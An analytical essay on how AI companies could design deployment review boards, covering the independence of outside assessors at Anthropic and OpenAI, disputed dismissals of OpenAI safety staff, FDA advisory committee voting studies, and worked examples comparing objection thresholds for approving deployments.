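Outside reviewers who assess a company's evidence face most of the same pressures as board members, and companies have published more about how they choose these reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the fullest criteria. Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic.

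Under another criterion, reviewers should not be teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. The concern is right, but "entirely" is lenient, because an organisation that relied on AI companies for 80% of its income could pass. The criteria also set no minimum gap between serving as a reviewer and working at Anthropic, in either order.

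Anthropic consults its directors about its choice of reviewer and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve it. Of the arrangements compared here, only this one lets somebody without a financial stake reject the company's choice. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

These protections do not apply to every report. Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

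### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Each organisation has its own agreement, and two have described theirs in some detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for conflicts of interest, so it can veto its own assessors. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

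Transluce controls what its public report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models an internal deployment board is meant to review. The directors will still learn what Transluce found about those models.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, negotiated four months of access to OpenAI for six people and the right to explain its working conditions publicly (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes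 it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

A right to describe the missing evidence is valuable, and many older audit arrangements lack one. But the report's readers still will not see that evidence. A board inside the company could do better by guaranteeing assessors that its members would see everything, including anything OpenAI's lawyers removed from the public version.

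*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's September 2026 principles for assessors, adds that the company wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is normal for security flaws and sensible when publication would help an attacker. It makes less sense when assessors find that OpenAI's own safety tests are poor, because a delay then mostly protects the company's reputation.

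Outside researchers complain mainly about access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

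OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI has done more than any rule required. However, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". To reach an independent view, assessors need access to what they are assessing as well as freedom from conflicts of interest.

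### Gaps in the evaluators' own rules

Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard misses several common conflicts of interest. Its employment question covers only evaluators who work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which outsiders know because METR disclosed it. The answer on the checklist was still "No", which was accurate because the question doesn't cover job talks.

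Academic journals usually ask about earlier years too. PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A deployment board that barred people for the same period might find few qualified outsiders, because so many people in the field have recently worked for an AI company. A twelve-month bar would be more practical, with members disclosing older jobs.

An evaluator can also have indirect financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Ties to both companies might balance, as they seemed to on the FDA's committees, but those were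 personal ties spread across many voters, while Goodfire is a single firm with ties to both.

The FDA has similarly paid less attention to conflicts of interest among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than among its scientific members, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026). Some of these representatives are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. A company that wants a member of the public on its board should therefore ask who funds that person's organisation.

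Reviewers' wish to be invited back is the hardest conflict of interest to remove. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the details are not yet final, so OpenAI will be deciding on that access around the time the first report is due. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 can't deal with this conflict. A company could address it by agreeing in advance to two or three rounds of assessment and letting directors, instead of the executives whose work is under review, choose who carries out the next ones.

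### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A board also relies on employees who are not members to run tests, raise objections and explain the company's systems to outside assessors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three such employees: Jasmine Wang, who co-led its work on safety cases; Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident; and Mikita Balesni, who worked on tests for misaligned behaviour.

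OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company needs to enforce such policies, because teams will put less in their files if they expect the contents to leak.

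Korbak, Wang and Balesni reject this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept managers informed. They also say that Wang had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the company to end it, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. The three deny leaking to the press and fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

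According to the Associated Press, Korbak also reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as evidence that AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so this is an advocate's view.

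Each side has an interest in its own version, and outsiders can't tell from the two accounts which is right. Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with people outside the company, but the sides disagree about whether the rules allowed what they did. A written list of what staff may share with an approved assessor would have left much less to argue about. The three ask for clear rules of this kind in their letter, and OpenAI would benefit from them too.

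OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns. Such a policy gives little protection when the employer claims another reason for a dismissal, because someone then has to determine the real reason. If the company's managers decide this, critics will not believe them even when they are right. A committee of directors could hear both sides before a dismissal takes effect, for review board members and for staff who have recently written a dissent or worked with an assessor. The company could cut off the person's access to its systems in the meantime.

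### Choosing the rules

The settings below are illustrative and assume a five-member board. No study has compared them on a working board. The evidence is strongest for preventing people with a stake only in the applicant from dominating the vote. The settings for pay and length of term are based mostly on reasoning about incentives.

| Choice | Suggested setting | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
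| Insiders and outsiders | Two employees from teams that neither built nor requested the model, and three outsiders with no shares in the company; no vote without at least two outsiders present | Employees' ties are exclusive to the applicant, but they know the company's systems | Outsiders need security clearance and time to learn the systems |
| Appointment | Directors choose members from a list that the chief executive can add to but not cut | Applicants tend to select people who already agree with them | Directors may know few suitable experts |
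| Terms | One three-year term, with staggered start dates and no renewal | Members have no reappointment to protect | The board loses experienced members |
| Removal | Only for written reasons, by a vote of directors after hearing the member | The decider can't clear out the board as Kennedy did | A weak member may stay too long |
| Recusal | No vote for anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked on the model or was employed by the team requesting it, or who has a bonus, job offer or close relationship at stake; they may answer questions | Keeps the expertise without the vote | The board needs trained alternates |
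| Pay | A fixed fee for outsiders, set for the whole term; directors set insiders' pay, with no launch bonus | A yes and a no pay the same | Good insiders may earn less than their colleagues |

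## Running the discussion and taking the vote

Five impartial members can approve a deployment 5–0 even though most of them privately doubt it. One cause is conformity, where members move towards what others have said or voted by more than the evidence warrants. Another is that members don't tell each other what they know. In 2007 the FDA changed how its advisory committees vote, and researchers have studied both problems using meetings from before and after the change.

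### Two routes to false unanimity

In sequential voting, members vote one after another and later voters know the earlier votes. Suppose each member of a five-person board forms a view that is right 80% of the time, and that the deployment is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the outset. The first two members vote yes. The third thinks the deployment is unsafe, but weighing the two earlier votes against their own view puts the odds at 4 to 1 that it is safe, so they vote yes. The fourth and fifth also think it is unsafe, and vote yes for the same reason. If the first two were wrong, the board has unanimously approved an unsafe deployment that three of its five members had judged correctly. Economists call this herding. It can happen even when every member votes reasonably, as here, where the last three votes add no information about whether the deployment is safe.

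The other route is the discussion itself. Groups tend to talk about facts everyone already knows. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of FDA committees in the journal Management Science, reviews the reasons. Explaining something only you know takes effort and may make you look foolish in front of experts, whereas repeating a shared fact is easy and makes everybody look competent.

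All five members of a board might have read that an agent passed its tests. One of them also knows that the monitoring system crashed last week, and another knows that the test computers lacked some of the access the agent will have at work. Each thinks their own fact is too minor to raise, so the board discusses the tests and votes yes. Changing how they vote would not help by itself, because no member knows both facts.

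### What changed at the FDA

Until mid-2007, the chair of an FDA committee would pick one member to vote aloud and explain the vote, then go round the table. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a doctor who was called on first in a 1999 vote on the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, committee members have all voted at once, by raising hands or pressing a button, and explained their votes afterwards.

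The Management Science researchers collected transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, at which committees voted on 1,091 questions about particular drugs and devices. The table gives their main before-and-after figures. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety warning on a drug's label.

| Outcome | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
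| Unanimous votes, adjusted for differences between meetings | 44.5% | 32.1% |
| Share of questions that named another voting member | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| New drugs that committees recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Recommended and approved drugs that later left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs without a boxed warning at approval that later received one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
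| Drugs with a boxed warning at approval that later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

The researchers also measured how varied each discussion was. They used software that places words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated how widely each meeting's words spread out. The spread increased after the switch, and in their analysis this increase explained 52.5% of the adjusted fall in unanimity.

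Their theory is that the voting method affects how hard members work before the vote. A member who expects to hear other people's votes first can learn their views without asking, but one who votes at the same moment as everyone else has to ask beforehand. The transcripts fit this theory. With simultaneous voting, members put more of their questions to each other, and speaking time became more even. A language program also rated their speech as more positive and more spontaneous, and found a smaller gap between the most and least confident-sounding speakers.

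The increase in variety was small, averaging about 3% per dimension. Discussion narrowed slightly in the five dimensions that accounted for about 30% of the variation, and widened in 93 of the other 95. This could mean that members raised more side issues, as the theory predicts. But software that measures vocabulary can't detect whether a new point mattered or whether only one person had known it.

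The figures also do not rule out herding. Once the researchers accounted for the variety of discussion, the remaining effect of the voting method was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is so imprecise that the effect could still be large.

### How well the study stands up

Every committee switched at the same time, so none kept the old method to serve as a comparison. The researchers tried to make up for this with several checks, and the results held. They looked only at the three years on either side of the change, compared meetings under the same chair, and examined committees in which at least three quarters of the members had served both before and after. They also dropped 23 meetings at which members voted by raising their hands and could see each other's votes and, separately, every vote after the first at each meeting.

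The checks on chairs and members make it unlikely that new people caused the change. The three-year window helps rule out a sudden reaction to the scandal over Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because of its risks. Nearly all of the window falls after the withdrawal, so such a reaction would appear on both sides of the comparison. The checks are less useful for ruling out the effect of the FDA's stricter conflict of interest rules, which arrived at almost the same time as the new voting method. The researchers adjusted for the dollar value of members' conflicts, but the rules may also have made members more careful in ways this figure doesn't capture.

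The evidence that committees gave better advice is much weaker than the evidence that they disagreed more, because only 11 drugs left the market. If the voting method made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would still occur by chance about 18% of the time.

Problems such as rare side effects have also had less time to emerge in drugs that committees reviewed more recently. The researchers allowed for this with a survival analysis, which compares how quickly bad outcomes occur. Only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant. The estimated reduction in their rate was 94%, which is implausibly large for the effect of a voting procedure. That estimate is based on only 20 warnings, in a model that also adjusts for more than a dozen other factors. For stronger warnings on drugs that already had a boxed warning, the estimated rate was almost five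 times as high, though this could easily be chance.

Another possible explanation for the fall in new boxed warnings is that more drugs already had one when they were approved. The published counts imply that the share was 39% before the switch and 53% after it. The researchers take these early warnings as a sign that committees had become better at spotting risks. But the FDA decides what goes on the label, and after Vioxx it had its own reasons to be stricter.

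There is good evidence that the switch to simultaneous voting reduced unanimity, fair evidence that it improved discussion, and thin evidence that it made drugs safer. That is enough for a deployment board to adopt simultaneous voting, since it takes almost no time or money.

### How many votes were herd votes

Newham and Midjord tried to measure herding directly, using 10,466 votes on 813 drug questions between 1996 and 2014. They also found that the share of questions with a unanimous vote fell from 48% to 29% after the switch. The average majority shrank only from 87% to 84%, so many of the panels that would have been unanimous before probably had just one or two dissenters.

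Newham and Midjord's model assumes that each member has some private evidence about the drug. Some members vote on that evidence alone, while others also consider the votes cast so far. The order of the sequential votes shows how strongly members follow each other, and the simultaneous votes show how often they agree when they can't see each other's votes. Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, in which the member would have voted the opposite way without seeing the earlier votes. With about 13 voters per question, that is roughly one herd vote per question.

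Temporary members were more easily swayed by earlier votes than regular members. An estimated 55% of temporary members paid attention to those votes, compared with 38% of regular members. An AI company that brings in a specialist for one difficult case should expect the same problem. The specialist may defer to people who are more familiar with the board, even when the specialist knows the most about the hazard.

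The 9% figure is probably too high because the model leaves out discussion. The Management Science study suggests that members agreed more under sequential voting partly because they had discussed fewer things. If so, the model's estimate of herding includes some of that agreement. Both studies support the same remedy, though they can't each explain the whole fall in unanimity. Newham and Midjord's simulations also suggest that sequential voting does the most harm when members have poor information, as they often will about a new AI model.

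### Votes that answered different questions

*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (2010), a French study of the same reform by Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa, draws on transcripts of 38 votes from the two and a half years before the switch. Because members voted aloud, they could attach conditions to their answers, and some answers no longer matched the question. This problem had little to do with the order of voting.

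In 2006 a committee considered whether the data showed that the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis. The official result was seven yes, eight no and one abstention. Four of the seven yes votes applied only to short-term use. Another member asked whether members could vote yes for short-term use and no for long-term use. The chair asked for a plain yes or no, and that member voted no, so the same opinion was counted on both sides.

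Conditions attached to votes could change a result. In 2005 a panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx should return to the market. Four of the 17 voted yes only with restrictions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Counting those four separately leaves 13 yes votes and 15 no votes.

Urfalino and Costa found that the share of votes that were unanimous fell from 45% to 36%. This was a smaller fall than in the other studies, and with so few votes it could easily be chance. The share with a majority of at least 75% hardly changed, from 69% to 71%. They conclude that experts usually agree because the evidence points one way. Abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1%, perhaps because people who would once have voted yes with reservations could no longer state those reservations when they voted.

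Most of a deployment board's approvals will have conditions, so members who vote yes will often have different deployments in mind. One member may mean "yes" and another "yes, if someone is on duty to stop the agent." The board should write the condition into the question before anyone votes. If members disagree about the condition, they can vote on the stricter version first and then on the looser one.

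### Who speaks first

Simultaneous voting may not remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, by David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee, examines meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005 at which the vote was split. Under sequential voting, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. There was weaker evidence of the same pattern under simultaneous voting.

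The finding does not rule out herding, which should push late voters into the majority, because Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete. Their result also concerns the discussion more than the vote. In his 2010 MIT doctoral thesis, *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, Broniatowski found that members of the minority asked their questions later and seemed less able to get colleagues to discuss the topics they cared about. Early speakers may decide what the meeting is about, and by the time the last member raises a different problem, the others may already have made up their minds.

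This study covers only one device panel, and its evidence for simultaneous voting is only just statistically significant. Some of the panel's meetings used simultaneous voting before 2007. If the larger Management Science study counted any such meetings as sequential, it probably underestimated the effect of the switch.

A deployment board should draw the speaking order at random for each file and have the chair speak last. If the head of security always speaks first, every meeting may turn into a discussion of security.

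### Whether to vote at all

Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, argued in 2023 that committees should spend more time on discussion and less on votes. He said committees exist to give advice, not to hold "gladiator votes" that lead people to complain when the agency disagrees. He thought that full-time civil servants should decide whether to approve a drug, and that the meetings were too short and sometimes lacked the right experts (Eglovitch, *Califf*, 2023). He also accepted that a vote is sometimes "crucial and helpful" (BioSpace, *FDA Commissioner Says Adcomm Reform, Funding and AI on Agency's Agenda*). In October 2023, Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the centre was steering its panels away from votes (McCarty, *FDA's Shuren says agency decidedly moving away from up-or-down vote*, 2023).

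The debate about reform followed the FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which an advisory committee had voted against. This timing weakens Califf's case, because an agency that has just overruled its advisers has an obvious interest in avoiding clear vote counts.

Other FDA officials wanted to keep the vote. Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, said that voting obliges members to explain why they chose yes or no. Richard Pazdur, the head of the agency's cancer centre, said that companies hear what they want to hear in ordinary review meetings, while a vote leaves no doubt, according to Eglovitch's *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (2024). Robert Steinbrook of the campaign group Public Citizen made the strongest argument, writing in *Optimizing the Food and Drug Administration's Use of and Processes for Advisory Committees* (2024) that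 without a vote, the FDA or a drug company can more easily "spin the discussion" and disregard the advice. A vote also makes the agency more likely to explain why it disagreed with the committee.

Committee members like voting too, though this is weaker evidence because voting gives them influence. When the Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members for *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87% gave voting the highest score for importance. The federation also cites a survey in which 95% of respondents wanted to keep votes on a product's benefits and risks. Only 414 of the 1,654 people invited replied, according to HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*.

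FDA panels have kept voting so far. Under a later commissioner, Marty Makary, FDA leaders tried to stop holding panel reviews of individual drugs (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). But in June 2026 a panel voted unanimously for Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, after a contentious meeting, another panel decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

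A deployment board needs to vote. If its refusal is binding, people must be able to tell whether it has refused. If it only advises, a discussion without a vote lets a chief executive pick out the comments that favor the launch and say the board was broadly supportive.

Califf is right that a yes-or-no vote discards a lot of information, but the board can collect that information as well. Urfalino and Costa report that in 1992 a committee of the Institute of Medicine considered asking FDA advisers to vote on a scale, for instance from one to nine, but rejected the idea as "too novel and formalistic". The idea came up again in 2024, when some people who commented on the FDA's reforms wanted members to rate the strength of the evidence in addition to voting or instead of it, according to HBW Insight. A board that already rates each hazard has such a scale, and can then take a yes-or-no vote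 to decide what happens to the deployment.

### A procedure for the meeting

The Management Science paper summarises its advice as "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". The procedure below applies this advice from the day the file arrives.

1. Before the meeting, each member reads the file alone and sends the board's secretary a rating for each hazard, a provisional verdict and the main reasons. Members also write down anything relevant that they think their colleagues may not know. The secretary keeps the ratings and verdicts sealed.
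2. The meeting opens without the applicants. In random order, each member presents the evidence that only they have, and nobody gives an opinion on the verdict yet. A member with nothing to add says so.
3. The applicants come in, answer questions and leave. They stay outside for the rest of the meeting, because members may hesitate to criticise a colleague's work while the colleague is listening.
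4. The members discuss each hazard. The chair asks quiet members for their views, including specialists who have no vote, and speaks last.
5. The chair reads out the exact question, including any conditions, and checks that everyone understands it in the same way. After that, discussion stops until the vote is over.
6. All members vote at the same moment, on named cards or electronically. A show of hands is a poor substitute, because people can look round before raising theirs.
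7. Each member then gives their reasons, again in random order. If the reasons show that members understood the question differently, the chair can reword it and hold another vote, but the first result stays in the record.
8. The secretary records every vote and reason. Dissenters write their own dissents, and the decider receives them unedited.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The FDA studies support the sixth, and the transcripts of members answering different questions support the fifth. The first two follow from research on why groups hold back information, but the FDA studies didn't test them. The first two steps also add perhaps an hour of work per member for each file, so a company might reserve them for cases that go to the full board.

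Sealed judgements also let the chair see whether members changed their minds before the vote. If three members privately doubted a deployment and all five then voted for it, the chair can ask the three why. They may have a good reason, such as two of them having misread a test result. If nobody can name any new evidence, the board should discuss the file again before sending its verdict to the decider.

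The rule about second votes comes from another of Urfalino and Costa's cases. In 2005 a panel voted twice on whether the painkiller Bextra should stay on the market, because two members had not given clear answers the first time. After someone complained about the number of abstentions in the first vote, ten members changed their votes in the second. A smaller majority still favoured the drug, but a reader who saw only the final result would not know how unsettled the panel had been.

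### Named votes among colleagues

FDA committees vote openly because, according to the FDA's guidance, each opinion should be "identified with that expert". Members of a company's board face different risks. An argument by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, which Urfalino and Costa apply to the FDA, helps explain why.

Bentham thought that votes should generally be public, because people behave better when the public can judge them. He made an exception when voters had more to fear from someone powerful than the public could hope to gain from watching. Secrecy protects voters who depend on someone else, since a boss can't punish a vote without knowing about it. But it doesn't help when voters share the applicant's interests, because someone who owns stock in the company will gain from an approval whether or not anyone knows how they voted.

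Critics of the FDA worry mostly that committee members share interests with drug makers, and open votes let them compare a member's votes with the member's financial ties. An AI company's employees share its interests too, but they also depend on it for their jobs. An engineer who votes against a model goes back to work with the people who wanted it and may need their help or good opinion for years, whereas a professor who votes against a drug goes back to a university that the drug's maker doesn't own. If the board meets in private, no public scrutiny offsets that pressure, and the executives waiting for the model are the people most likely to see how each member voted.

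The Management Science paper acknowledges that its results come from outsiders. It suggests that members of a permanent committee inside an organisation may have more to lose by dissenting, which could make simultaneous voting more valuable there. That is possible, but the paper's theory leaves out members who vote strategically to protect their position. Simultaneous voting stops members from copying colleagues' votes, but they can still work out beforehand what the head of research wants.

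A secret ballot would work poorly on a board of five. A 5–0 vote reveals everyone's choice, and after an hour's discussion most people could guess who dissented in a 4–1 vote. Secrecy would also prevent anyone from matching votes to the reasons behind them, or from checking later whether a member always sided with the same team.

It would be better to record the names but limit who sees them. The directors' committee that oversees the board and any outside assessors would get the full record. The team that asked for the deployment, the executives above it and the decider would get only the totals and the reasons, without names. Colleagues will sometimes recognise a dissenter's argument anyway, so insiders still need directors to control their pay and removal. The directors can also compare the sealed judgements with the final votes. If employees move towards approval during meetings much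 more often than outside members do, the directors should ask them privately why.

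## Choosing the decision rule

A decision rule turns members' votes into the board's verdict. A simple majority, the familiar choice, suits decisions in which wrongly approving and wrongly refusing do about the same harm. Wrongly approving a deployment can harm the company and everyone around it far more than wrongly refusing one, so a deployment board may want to refuse even when most members would approve.

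### How many objections should stop a deployment

Suppose five members review each deployment, and each has a 0.7 chance of objecting if it is unsafe and a 0.2 chance if it is safe. They judge independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. These numbers are made up for illustration.

If one objection is enough for refusal, an unsafe deployment gets through only when all five members miss the problem. The chance of that is about 0.2% (0.3⁵). But all five approve a safe deployment only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the board refuses about two thirds of the safe ones. Requiring more objections lets more deployments of both kinds through.

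Choosing between the rules requires two more invented inputs. Suppose 5% of deployments are unsafe, and a false approval causes a loss of 50, compared with 1 for a false refusal. The expected loss per deployment is then 0.05 × 50 × the share of unsafe deployments approved, plus 0.95 × the share of safe deployments refused.

| Objections needed to refuse | Unsafe deployments refused | Safe deployments refused | Expected loss | Expected loss if all members copy one judgement half the time |
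|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 67.2% | 0.645 | 0.792 |
| Two | 96.9% | 26.3% | 0.327 | 0.633 |
| Three (a majority) | 83.7% | 5.8% | 0.463 | 0.701 |

The two-objection rule is the best of the three for any cost ratio from about 30 to about 270, so the company needs only a rough idea of the ratio. The result depends more on how good the members are. If each noticed only half of the unsafe deployments, the one-objection rule would do just as well as the two-objection rule, because a board of weak reviewers can't safely ignore a lone objection.

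In the last column, members no longer always judge independently. On half of the deployments, all five adopt one person's judgement, perhaps because the chair is persuasive. On those deployments, the board is no better than that one person, who misses 30% of unsafe deployments. Across all deployments, a board using the two-objection rule now catches only 83.5% of the unsafe ones, and its loss nearly doubles. Two objections is still the best rule, but copying increases the loss more than choosing a majority rule would have if members had judged independently.

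### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for committees is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each member of a group has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that members judge independently. Then, for groups with an odd number of members, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. In the example, one member catches 70% of unsafe deployments, a majority vote of five members catches 83.7%, and a majority vote of eleven would catch 92.2%.

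The theorem considers only how often the group is right, not how much harm each mistake does, so it doesn't show that majority rule is best. Its independence assumption is also hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that secret ballots are not enough, because people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. In a more realistic version of the theorem, even an enormous group is only about as accurate as its shared evidence allows.

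All five members of a deployment board read the same file, so if the applicants left out a failed test, a board of fifty would be misled just as easily. The company would do better to pay for a second analysis than for more members. Extra members can make the board worse if they are much less competent than the existing ones.

### Why a unanimity rule can backfire

The one-objection rule requires a unanimous vote to approve, much as some juries need a unanimous vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring unanimity can increase wrongful convictions when jurors vote strategically. A juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A doubtful juror may reason that so many colleagues are unlikely to be wrong, and vote to convict too. If everyone reasons like this, the jury can convict someone whom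 several jurors privately thought innocent. In their model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

The same thing happens on the example board when a member has a concern under the one-objection rule. Objecting changes the verdict only if the other four members have seen nothing wrong. When just one of five honest reviewers is worried, the chance that the deployment is unsafe is 0.4%. A false approval is 50 times as bad as a false refusal in this example, so refusal makes sense only when that chance is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A member who wants only the best outcome would therefore not object.

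If all members kept quiet about their concerns, however, silence would no longer be evidence that a deployment is safe. In equilibrium, each member voices about 73% of their concerns. The board then catches 97.2% of unsafe deployments, barely more than under the two-objection rule with honest votes, but it refuses 54.5% of safe ones, about twice as many as under that rule.

The two-objection rule gives members no such reason to keep quiet. An objection changes the verdict only if exactly one colleague also objects. In that case, two of the five members are worried and the chance of danger is 3.3%, above the 2% cutoff, so a worried member should object.

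Real boards talk before they vote, and this weakens the case against unanimity. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) extended the jury models by letting a divided jury end in a mistrial and by allowing limited communication between jurors. With either change, and under fairly general conditions, jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimity then outperforms every other rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared laboratory groups deciding by simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. The rules led to very different results when members couldn't talk, but discussion greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under all three rules.

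But a company shouldn't rely on discussion to fix the problems with a unanimity rule. According to *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, completely open debate is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that all members want the same things. An outside expert and an employee with shares in the company can't assume that about each other.

### How existing rules compare

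The table applies several real kinds of rule to the example, with independent members again.

| Rule | Unsafe deployments refused | Safe deployments refused | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB majority, five members present | 83.7% | 5.8% | 0.463 |
| IRB majority, four present | 91.6% | 18.1% | 0.381 |
| IRB majority, three present | 78.4% | 10.4% | 0.639 |
| One officer decides alone | 70.0% | 20.0% | 0.940 |
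| Majority of five, and one of the five has a veto | 89.6% | 22.2% | 0.472 |
| Two objections among five | 96.9% | 26.3% | 0.327 |

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a majority of the members present to approve a study, so attendance changes how strict an IRB is. With five members present, two objections can't block approval. If one supporter leaves, the same two objections can, because the two remaining supporters are not a majority of four. The board becomes stricter by accident, though in this example it also performs better. With only three present, it is much more likely to miss a danger. A deployment board should fix both the number of voters and the number of objections needed to block approval, and call in alternates when members are absent.

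A deployment board should count abstentions against approval, as IRBs do, because a member who can't tell whether an agent is safe has not found it safe. Under a two-objection rule, the company would have to state in writing that an abstention counts as an objection.

An FDA advisory committee reports its vote tally without applying a threshold, and the tally gives more information than a verdict would. In the example, a 4–1 vote for approval implies a 0.4% chance that the deployment is unsafe, and a 3–2 vote implies 3.3%, nine times as much. Under a majority rule, both votes would count simply as approvals. Without a threshold, however, the decision-maker can choose how many objections matter after seeing how many there are. A deployment board can avoid this by setting its threshold in advance and reporting the tally as well.

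In the example, an officer who decides alone does hardly better than a company that refuses everything, which would have a loss of 0.95. Giving one of the five members a veto on top of a majority rule does not help either, because the board then refuses nearly as many safe deployments as under the two-objection rule and approves three times as many unsafe ones. A veto makes more sense if its holder is much better than the other members at spotting a particular hazard. The head of security, for instance, might have a veto over proposals to run an agent in an isolated environment, but not over every file.

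At OpenAI, any one senior leader can stop a training run. When one objection is enough, a leader with a mild doubt might stay silent because the others seem satisfied. That would be less likely if the leaders each recorded their judgement before seeing the others'.

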